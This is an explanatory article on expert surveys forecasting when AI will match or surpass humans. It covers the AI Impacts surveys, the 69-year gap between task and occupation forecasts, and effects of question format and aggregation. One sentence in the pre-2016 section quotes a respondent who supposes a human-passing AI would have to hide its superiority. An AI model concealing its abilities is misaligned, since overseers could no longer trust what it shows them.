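# Expert Surveys on When AI Will Surpass Humans in Military, Scientific and Economic Tasks, and How Question Wording Changes the Answers

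## How expert surveys turn opinions into dates

Expert surveys are one of the main sources of evidence on when artificial intelligence (AI) will outperform people. The British computer scientist Donald Michie ran an early one in 1972, with 67 respondents. Since 2006, academics and research institutes have run more than a dozen surveys of AI researchers, professional forecasters, economists and security officials. The tasks they cover include the military, scientific and economic work that gives states and firms their power.

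The dates run from the early 2030s to the next century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology. Much of it comes from what counts as outperforming people, whether the questions are about what machines could do or what they will actually be doing, and how hundreds of answers are reduced to a single year.

### What the respondents are dating

In the strict sense, superhuman performance means doing a task better than the best human specialists, or nearly the best. Surveys have used many other thresholds. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about machines able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", and coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) kept the term but set a much higher threshold,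 requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The HLMI dates from the two surveys therefore refer to different events.

The standard of human performance can also vary within one questionnaire. Grace and colleagues, who ran their surveys through the research group AI Impacts, also asked about 39 narrower tasks. The machine had to fold laundry as well as the median clothing store employee and beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft 2 at least half the time. It only had to translate as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation.

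A date also depends on which kind of event the survey asks about. A task is *feasible* for AI once someone could build a system to do it, even if nobody builds or uses one. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, and to ignore whether the laboratory would want to. *Adoption* happens when organizations start using such a system, and cost, regulation and habit can delay it for years. An *economic effect* is a change in employment, wages or output large enough to measure. If a truck could drive itself as well as a professional, the task would be feasible even while freight companies kept hiring drivers and employment figures had not changed.

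Respondents may confuse these even when instructed to keep them apart. In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggested that some people had read a question about automating occupations as one about adoption, although its wording ruled that out.

### One person's answers

Few experts have a firm view of the exact year, but they can estimate how likely the event is to have happened by each future year. These estimates form a probability distribution, which can be drawn as a cumulative curve that starts near zero and climbs toward 100 percent. The *median* is the year at which the curve crosses 50 percent, so the expert thinks the event is as likely to come before that year as after it.

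A median doesn't measure how sure a respondent is. If one respondent puts the 10, 50 and 90 percent points at 15, 20 and 25 years from now, and another puts them at 3, 20 and 66 years, both have a median of 20 years, but the range between their 10 and 90 percent points is 10 years for the first and 63 for the second.

Surveys commonly collect three such points from each person, either as years for given probabilities or as probabilities for given years. The choice of format itself shifts the answers. To turn the three points into a full curve, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. The probability that the event falls around year t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where the shape k and the scale θ are adjustable. They choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve's probabilities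 at the three points and the stated ones.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points but generally not three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found that most fits were acceptable, but the worst matched two points and nearly ignored the third. One respondent had given the event a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent, which multiplies the odds several hundred times. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

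### Many answers, one date

An *aggregate forecast* is one probability distribution, or one date, computed from many respondents' answers. For each future year, Grace and colleagues average all respondents' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. These averages form a new cumulative curve, and the headline date is the year when that curve crosses 50 percent.

A small example shows what this does. Take three respondents, A, B and C, with medians of 10, 20 and 200 years. Give each of them an exponential distribution, which is the gamma with k = 1:

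F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Here F(t) is the probability that the event has happened within t years, and m is the person's median. Setting t equal to m gives 1 − ½, or 50 percent, as it should.

| Years from the survey | A (m = 10) | B (m = 20) | C (m = 200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 27.6% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 43.9% |
| 25 | 82% | 58% | 8% | 49.5% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 16% | 65.0% |
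| 150 | over 99% | 99% | 41% | 80.0% |

The averaged curve reaches 50 percent at about 25 years. The median of the three medians is 20 years, and their mean is about 77 years (230 divided by 3). If the survey had taken place in 2023, a journalist could have reported 2048, 2043 or 2100 from the same three opinions without making an arithmetic mistake.

C accounts for most of the difference. If C's median were 2,000 years instead of 200, the mean of the medians would rise to 677 years, the median of the medians would stay at 20, and the averaged curve would cross 50 percent at about 29 years. The crossing would stay there even if C answered "never", because C's probability in any year cannot fall below zero. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years in 2023 and found that the exact figure made no difference to their results.

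Averaging the years themselves would have been misleading because a few very late dates can pull the mean far above the median. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw 2023 answers, the median time until a 50 percent chance that machines could take over every occupation is 70 years, while the mean is roughly 784,000 years. Müller and Bostrom found a smaller gap, with a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for their 50 percent dates, even though they allowed no year later than 5000 and left "never" answers out of their averages.

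Averaging the curves also has a drawback, which affects the later dates. In the example, the averaged curve takes 150 years to reach 80 percent, whereas the curve for B, the middle respondent, takes 46. If one of the three had answered "never", the averaged curve could not pass 67 percent at all. Adamczewski found throughout the 2023 data that the mean of the curves gives earlier dates than the median at low probabilities and later dates at high ones. Adamczewski preferred the median, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

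Another candidate, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. It combines forecasts of 0.1 and 10 percent into about 1 percent, while a plain average gives about 5 percent. Adamczewski could not apply it because, in almost any year, many of the fitted curves are effectively at 0 or 100 percent.

Every method of averaging hides the disagreement among respondents. After pooling the 2023 questions on tasks and occupations, Adamczewski found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent. The thin band around the averaged curve in AI Impacts' charts shows how precisely a large sample estimates the average, and it would stay thin however much respondents disagreed. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as the dates for 20 and 80 percent probability, instead of a single year.

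### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything are hard to score because they concern a single event that may be decades away. A weather forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain can be scored the next day. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and the average over a few hundred days gives a good indication of skill. For machines outperforming people, even the event itself would be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If it happened in 2027, it would not refute someone who gave a median of 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027.

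People may disagree about whether the event has happened. One milestone in a 2009 survey was the Turing test, which a machine passes if it can be taken for a human in conversation. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some participants asked which version the organizers meant, and the organizers steered them toward a one-hour conversation because chatbots might game the five-minute one. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, one expert wrote back unable to say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

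Forecasters also lack practice at predicting such distant events. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on psychological research that finds experts judge well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and gives them quick feedback. Researchers predicting when human-level AI will arrive get very little feedback, since they can spend a whole career on the question without learning the answer.

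Survey designers have two partial remedies. They can ask about narrower tasks, for which forecasts can be checked within a few years, and some of these forecasts can be checked already. They can also recruit *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, though it is hard to test whether their skill carries over to events decades away.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Small changes in wording shift the answers a lot, which they treat as evidence against the accuracy of any single aggregate. They also note that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other fields. Averaging works when individual errors point in different directions, but if most AI researchers err in the same direction, a larger sample won't remove that bias.

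### The surveys before 2016

In 1972, the most common answer among Michie's respondents was that computing at adult human level was more than 50 years away. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of those voting said it would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, got earlier dates from a smaller and keener group. In March 2009 they surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. Participants disagreed about which milestones would come first. One, quoted in *How Long Till Human-Level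 AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), expected AI to produce Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass for human would have to hide its superiority. Two years later, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, got dates of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for the same probabilities from 35 conference participants, and described their survey as a small study of a self-selected group.

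Müller and Bostrom sought a broader sample in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI-related conferences (65 percent of whom replied), the 100 most-cited AI authors (29 percent), and members of a Greek professional association (10 percent). Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, while 72 came from the AGI meetings. The objection is fair, but it affects the dates only modestly, since the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040 in the AGI group and 2050 among the most-cited authors. Refusals are harder to correct for. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, declined to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a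 waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for answers and got three, too few to show whether skeptics had stayed away.

Armstrong and Sotala studied published predictions instead. From a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, they took the 95 that gave a timeline and reduced each to a single date for human-level AI. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They also tested the idea that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan.

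They concluded that experts had shown no sign of adding anything on this question, and that anyone using an AI timeline should widen its error bars a great deal. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, for two reasons. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the failed predictions lean toward short horizons. The database also includes only predictions that people chose to publish, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala worked, has noted that people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to publish theirs. Inviting researchers from a fixed list reduces the second problem, and from 2016 AI Impacts did this with researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

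## Tasks or occupations: the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has used almost the same questionnaire in each of its surveys, so the results show how researchers' expectations have changed. They changed a great deal between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 answers are also puzzling, because researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116.

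### Who answered, and what they saw

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, the summer 2022 survey had 738, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

For the first two surveys, Grace and colleagues invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. The wider pool hardly changed the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Authors with and without papers at the two original conferences gave dates for a 50 percent chance of HLMI that were three months apart. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the gap was about six years, which is small compared with the changes between surveys.

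To keep the survey short, the organizers gave each person a random selection of the questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, with each question going to different people. Each respondent also saw four of the 39 narrower tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. Because assignment was random, the groups differ only by chance, so if one question's group gave much later dates than another's, the cause must lie in the questions or in what came just before them. A separate random draw decided whether each person gave years or probabilities, and the published forecasts combine both formats.

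According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organizers also tested questions on volunteers, who said aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. Some of the explanations for the 69-year gap later came from these sessions.

### Single tasks and single jobs

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, 32 of which had also appeared in the 2022 survey. Many have economic value, such as handling unusual requests in telephone banking, folding laundry, wiring a new house, patching a security flaw in widely used software, or building a website that takes payments. Researchers gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected the payment website to be feasible within five years and the house wiring in 17.

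Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the shifts among respondents who gave years, comparing averages after dropping the most extreme answers. Only seven shifts were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, all toward earlier dates, and the rest were small enough to be chance. The clearest was for writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, which moved about six years earlier. They found no detectable change for folding laundry. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so it makes sense that expectations moved more for writing than for laundry.

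The comparison with 2016 looks quite different. Forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare. Part of this may be because some forecasts had little room to move earlier but could still move later. Forecasts in 2016 put translation at 2024 and high school essays at 2026, and someone answering in October 2023 could hardly give a much earlier date. The questionnaire also kept every old task, whether or not the organizers thought AI could already do it. The forecast for best-selling fiction, which had plenty of room to move earlier, went from 2049 in the 2016 survey to around 2030 in AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results.

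Researchers also estimated when four whole occupations would be fully automatable, which the questionnaire defines as the point when unaided machines can do the job better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, gives dates of 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery. All three dates were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the date for the fourth occupation, AI researcher, moved earlier.

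Grace and colleagues plotted the 2023 occupation dates without listing them, but the order of the items on their chart narrows them down. Truck driver is between two tasks that were each about 12 years away, so its date is about 2035. Retail salesperson comes shortly before, in the first half of the 2030s. Surgeon comes after a task dated 2050, and its date is later than the 2053 estimate from the 2016 survey.

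A later predicted date doesn't always mean that researchers think a job has become harder to automate. In 2016 they expected retail sales to be automated in 15 years, and in 2023 in at most about 12, so the expected wait was shorter even though the predicted date was later. For truck driving, the expected wait was 11 years in 2016 and about 12 in 2023, so researchers seem to have decided that more work remained than they had thought.

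Grace and colleagues report that forecasts for all four occupations became earlier between 2022 and 2023. Among the respondents who gave years, the expected wait fell by about six years for surgeons and three and a half for retail salespeople, but did not measurably change for truck drivers.

### Every task and every occupation

HLMI is reached when machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL when "all occupations are fully automatable." For both, respondents were to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

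| Event | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

(For FAOL in 2016, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text and 2138 in an appendix.)

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months before the next survey. Chance is unlikely to explain the second shift. Among respondents who gave years, the expected wait fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62, so it clearly fell, but by an uncertain amount. The earlier FAOL figures are weaker still, since they come from 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The apparent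 rise from 2136 to 2164 may be noise.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, so sampling noise can't explain it. On the face of it, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, deciding whether to operate, cutting and stitching. Anything left over, such as deciding what to do next, is also a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and every other job. FAOL might even come first, because people do many tasks that belong to no occupation. The wording of the definitions also suggests an earlier FAOL, since HLMI requires machines that *can* do the work, while FAOL requires only that such machines "could be built".

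Anyone who accepts this reasoning should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for any given year, but the 2023 forecasts give it a lower one. The chance of HLMI reaches 10 percent in 2027, while the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 10 percent until 2037. Averaging the respondents' curves cannot produce this reversal, because if every researcher's FAOL curve lay on or above their HLMI curve, the averaged curves would too. The averaging method does affect the size of the gap. Adamczewski's median of the individual answers for FAOL was 70 years, compared with 93 from the averaged curve, but even 70 is nearly three times the 24 years for HLMI.

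Two other sets of answers also fit the HLMI date better. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to 24 years than to 93. This estimate is crude because it ignores the acceleration that most respondents reported, and because progress in one area is weak evidence about "every task."

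In another question, 282 respondents assumed that HLMI existed and estimated how soon afterward machine intelligence would be *vastly* better than humans at all professions. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected machines to meet this much higher standard less than thirty years after HLMI. Medians from different questions can't be combined exactly, but it is hard to see why FAOL, a lower standard, should take nearly seventy years after HLMI.

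### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is an effect of wording. They also suggest that respondents may have pictured two different events, and they point out that the questions differed in an instruction about scientific progress and in which questions came before them.

Respondents may have thought that automating an occupation takes more than automating each of its tasks. HLMI could consist of many separate machines, each good at a few tasks, while automating a job might seem to require one system that does all of the job's tasks and works reliably for years. That would be a reasonable distinction, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades, because designing and building such a system is itself a set of tasks that machines would already do better than people under HLMI.

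Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption, since the phrase "full automation of labor" suggests an economy without human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the question told respondents to leave out. Someone working quickly through a survey of about 16 minutes could easily make the same mistake. However, the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, shortly before the FAOL question. The occupation forecasts are also hard to reconcile with a widespread misreading. If respondents had been thinking about when employers would stop hiring people, they would probably not have put the automation of truck drivers and shop assistants only about a decade away.

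The 2023 forecasts also suggest that a fixed delay between invention and use does not explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. They put a 10 percent chance of HLMI at 4 years away and of FAOL at 14, and a 50 percent chance at 24 and 93 years. FAOL was therefore expected to take between three and four times as long at both points. A fixed delay would have added roughly the same number of years at each, though different respondents may have had different delays in mind.

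In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues raised another possibility based on their test sessions, which is that people may think of "tasks" as desk work and of "occupations" as including physical work. Surgery fits this idea because its predicted date falls after HLMI, but the rest of the evidence fits less well. Researchers expected machines to be able to wire a house before HLMI, and to drive a truck earlier still. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sports (39). Most of these are desk jobs, although health care includes plenty of hands-on work. Many respondents were apparently naming work close to their own.

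The instruction about science is easier to check. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." People answering about FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research, any of which would push the date back. If the HLMI curve rises evenly from 10 percent in 2027 to 50 percent in 2047, it reaches about 30 percent in 2037, when the FAOL curve is at 10 percent. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to see roughly a two-thirds chance that something would stop progress before 2037. But the same people, without any instruction about disruption, gave truck driving an even chance of becoming automatable by about 2035, so they can't have expected to lose most of the next decade's research. Disruption may account for some of the gap, particularly at later dates, but it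 is unlikely to account for most of it.

The order of the questions looks like the strongest remaining candidate. Before people saw the FAOL question about all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and give dates for that. A respondent who had just said that judges would take 100 years, for example, could not consistently say that all occupations would take 50. People asked about HLMI had not answered these earlier questions, and may have taken "every task" to mean something closer to "tasks in general."

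Respondents seem to have tied their FAOL answer to the job they had just named as the last to be automated. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for that job to be automated fell by about 32 years, close to the 37.5-year drop for FAOL and far more than the 12.5-year drop for HLMI. This is weak evidence at best, because the margins of error are wide and a person who expects slow progress will give late dates to both questions anyway.

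Question order can't fully explain the later dates either. In 2023 the dates for surgeon and AI researcher were later than the date for HLMI, and respondents gave them before they were asked about the last occupation. Something about asking for jobs instead of tasks had already made the dates later. But the gap with HLMI is probably much smaller than 69 years for surgeons, since the 2016 survey's date for them was 2053 and the 2023 chart groups surgery with items expected far sooner than FAOL.

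If question order mainly explains the gap between the two dates, it is still unclear which one deserves more trust. Thinking about the job that is hardest to automate could distort the answer by fixing attention on one extreme case, or improve it by making people notice that "all" includes the hard cases. If it improves the answer, 2116 would be the more considered forecast, and 2047 would be a forecast for something less than every task.

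### An experiment that would separate them

The existing surveys can't settle this because the differences always come together. Everyone who saw the word "occupation" also answered the warm-up questions and received no instruction about disruption. A new survey could vary each of these independently:

- the event, described as every task or as every occupation
- the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, included or left out
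- the warm-up questions about particular jobs and the last job, included or left out

This gives eight versions, and each respondent would receive one at random. The 2023 survey collected 2,488 answers to the two questions combined. Divided among eight versions, that would be about 311 answers each, more than the whole FAOL sample of 2022.

If the warm-up questions are the cause, the four versions that include them should produce later dates, for both tasks and occupations. If disruption is the cause, the instruction alone should make the dates earlier. If people see automating jobs as a different event, the occupation versions should still produce later dates when everything else is equal. The causes could also interact. For example, the warm-up questions might produce later dates only when the question is about occupations, and the design would show this too. Because the answers vary so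 widely, an effect of several decades would be easier to detect than one of five years.

Detecting misreadings takes a further step, because a person who confuses feasibility with adoption will do so in every version that uses the word "occupation." After giving a date, respondents could say whether they had pictured machines in use or machines that someone could build, and whether they had included physical work. A smaller group could answer both main questions, see the logical conflict between their dates, and choose one to revise. Their choice would show which date they held less firmly.

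### After October 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, so the dates of 2047 and 2116 are no longer the newest it has collected. In October 2025, project lead Katja Grace described the results as "coming soon" in the AI Impacts FAQ, and in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. AI Impacts has since announced the 2024 results, with 1,580 respondents, under a headline calling advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought."

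The 2023 answers were collected less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and even the 2024 responses are now two years old. The timing of a survey can matter a lot, since the HLMI date barely moved for six years and then moved by 13 years in little more than one. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for the first general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus uses a different definition and a different group of forecasters, so the change can't be applied directly to HLMI, but it makes 2047 a doubtful guide to what AI researchers would answer today.

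## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) combines answers to two versions of the same question. A random half of the respondents in the AI Impacts surveys got *fixed-probabilities questions*, which ask how many years it will take for an event to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half got *fixed-years questions*, which ask how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last horizon was 40 years, because Grace and colleagues kept a mistake from an earlier questionnaire so that the surveys would stay comparable. Each respondent got the same format throughout.

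Question format made a large difference in 2023. The 875 people who gave years put a 50 percent chance on HLMI by 2040, 17 years out, while the 837 who gave probabilities put the same chance on 2057, 34 years out. The format should make no difference to someone with a settled view, because the answers to both versions are points on the same curve.

### The same direction every time

Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The online essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, puts the HLMI gap at about 20 years in each of the three surveys. The evidence from 2016 alone was weak. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression that controls for respondents' region, gender, seniority and citations. It implies that people who supplied years expected HLMI about 29 percent sooner than those who supplied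 probabilities, with a margin of error from 1 to 49 percent. But the effect appeared in every forecasting question that year and in the pilot studies, and two larger surveys have since found it too.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. The page says AI Impacts had not seen the bias elsewhere, but the paper on the 2016 survey cites earlier forecasting research that found differences between the two formats.

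The pattern complicates comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked for years, so the closest match for their dates is the 2040 figure from the fixed-probabilities half, not the combined 2047. (Their definition of HLMI was also easier to meet.)

### What respondents typed

Adamczewski tabulated the 2023 answers before fitting any curves. These are the medians for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

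| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People who gave years typically put a 10 percent chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50 percent chance 20 years away. People who gave probabilities put them 10 and 40 years away, twice as far. For FAOL, the answers can be compared directly only at 10 percent, where the dates are 40 and 50 years away.

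The gap also appears for single occupations. The typical fixed-years respondent gave a 50 percent chance that fully automating the work of retail salespeople would be feasible by 2043. Among respondents who were asked for a year instead, about 85 percent said the chance would reach 50 percent in 2043 or earlier.

### What might cause the gap

The surveys did not set out to find the cause, but the published answers narrow it down.

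One possible explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A list of 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest that the event belongs in that range, which would push back the answers of respondents who expected it within five years. But respondents did not base their answers only on a year's position in the list. For the same 20-year horizon, the median answer was 50 percent for retail salespeople, 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL. Anchoring also fits the FAOL results poorly. The typical person who supplied years put the 50 percent date for FAOL 70 years away, beyond every year on the list, so a pull toward the listed years should have made the fixed-years answers earlier, but they were somewhat later. A proper test would show different groups different years, such as 10, 20 and 50 or 20, 50 and 100, and compare the chance they give for year 20. The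 2023 survey showed everyone the same years for any given question.

Respondents may also be reluctant to state high probabilities. A fixed-probabilities question supplies the 90 percent, and the respondent only has to give a year. In a fixed-years question the respondent has to enter the probability, and a cautious person might stop at 70 percent. Still, more than a quarter of fixed-years respondents gave a 100 percent chance that AI could do the job of retail salespeople within 50 years, so many were willing to give high numbers. Caution may widen the gap between the formats at high probabilities, but it doesn't explain why the fixed-years dates for HLMI are already twice as far away at 10 percent.

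Fixed-probabilities questions also imply that the event will eventually become 90 percent likely. Anyone who doubts this has to write "never". Grace and colleagues entered each "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 90 percent chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, so at most about four of the 875 respondents could have written it. We can't tell from the data how many others had doubts but gave a number anyway.

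Some of the gap may come from people misreading the question. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible when each figure should include the earlier ones. Some of these people had probably given the chance for each separate period. Suppose someone expects a 20 percent chance in the first ten years, 30 percent in the next ten and 50 percent in the thirty after that. The correct entries are 20, 50 and 100, but a person who misreads the question enters 20, 30 and 50, which moves the 50 percent date from year 20 to year 50. Grace and colleagues kept answers that added up to 100 unless the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, so some misread answers could have stayed in. Anyone with the public data could drop every answer that adds up to 100 and see how much the gap shrinks. It would probably not close,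 because the first entry means the same under both readings and the HLMI gap already exists at ten years.

The last possible explanation is the curve fitting, since three answers do not determine a whole distribution. The raw answers rule this out as the main cause for HLMI, but it is a real problem for FAOL. The typical fixed-years respondent gave FAOL only a 10 percent chance by the last year on the list, so any 50 percent date for that person is an extrapolation. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would have said 2 percent by year 20 and 10 percent by year 50. Weibull and lognormal curves, both common choices for waiting times, can each match those two answers and stay near zero at year 10, but the Weibull curve reaches 50 percent after about 142 years and the lognormal after about 229. The former AI Impacts employee distrusts the survey's dates beyond 2100 for this reason, and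 because a fitted curve always rises to 100 percent, even for people who think the event may never happen.

### How far the statistics move the date

The choice of curve matters much less for the combined forecast of hundreds of respondents than for one person's forecast. The original gamma curves fit more than 15 percent of the responses very badly, but none of the alternatives Adamczewski tried changed the combined forecast much.

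Pooling had a larger effect, mostly at probabilities other than 50 percent. Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median respondent instead of the average and merges the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Version | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

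(Adamczewski's recalculation of the original FAOL forecast comes out six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 comes from averaging. When Adamczewski plotted the chances that respondents' curves gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, they fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent. The average cannot reach 80 percent until most of the doubters' curves have risen, which happens long after any date the fixed-years respondents were considering. The median reaches 80 percent once half the respondents' curves do. HLMI answers were less polarized, so the 80 percent date for HLMI is in the early 2100s.

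For either question alone, Adamczewski's methods give nearly the same 50 percent date as the original methods. The date moves from 2047 to 2073 because the FAOL answers are mixed in, so the wording of the question affects the headline date more than the statistics applied afterward. Adamczewski argues for merging on practical grounds, because readers will remember one number whatever a paper reports. Of seven papers that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date. But no respondent was asked the merged question that 2073 answers, and merging hides an unexplained disagreement between the two wordings.

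### Asking how far the field has come

The surveys also asked respondents to estimate what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered, which gives a date without asking for a future year or a probability. Grace and colleagues calculated the date by assuming that the pace each person reported would stay constant. If an area covered 20 percent of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years, and 20 of them would remain.

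The median projection was 19 years, close to the 17 years from fixed-probabilities questions and well below the 34 from fixed-years questions. It is a weak tiebreaker, though, because small changes in the fraction change the result a great deal. If the area in the example had covered 15 percent of the distance, 28 years would remain, and with 25 percent only 15 would. The median respondent had also worked in the area for just five years, a short period to extrapolate from.

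The 19-year figure may include years already worked. The formula published by Grace and colleagues divides the time worked by the fraction of the distance covered, which gives the total time from the start. They compare the result directly with the 24-year wait for HLMI, which counts from 2023. If they did not subtract the years already worked, the remaining wait is shorter than 19 years.

Even a correct figure would only describe when the median area reaches human level. Half of the areas would still be below human level then, and HLMI covers every task, which suggests a later date for HLMI. Two other considerations suggest an earlier one. A straight-line extrapolation leaves out the acceleration that 60 percent of respondents reported. Also, some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods, and machines might master every task without all of the methods succeeding. The answers are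 not enough to determine the net effect.

### Supplying example odds

The largest known wording effect in this field comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity. In it, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, one group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked another way. A full six orders would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

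The examples and the "1 in X" format appeared together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The examples may have helped people express a tiny probability they already had in mind, or they may have acted as anchors, since the lightning example gave people a very small number to start from.

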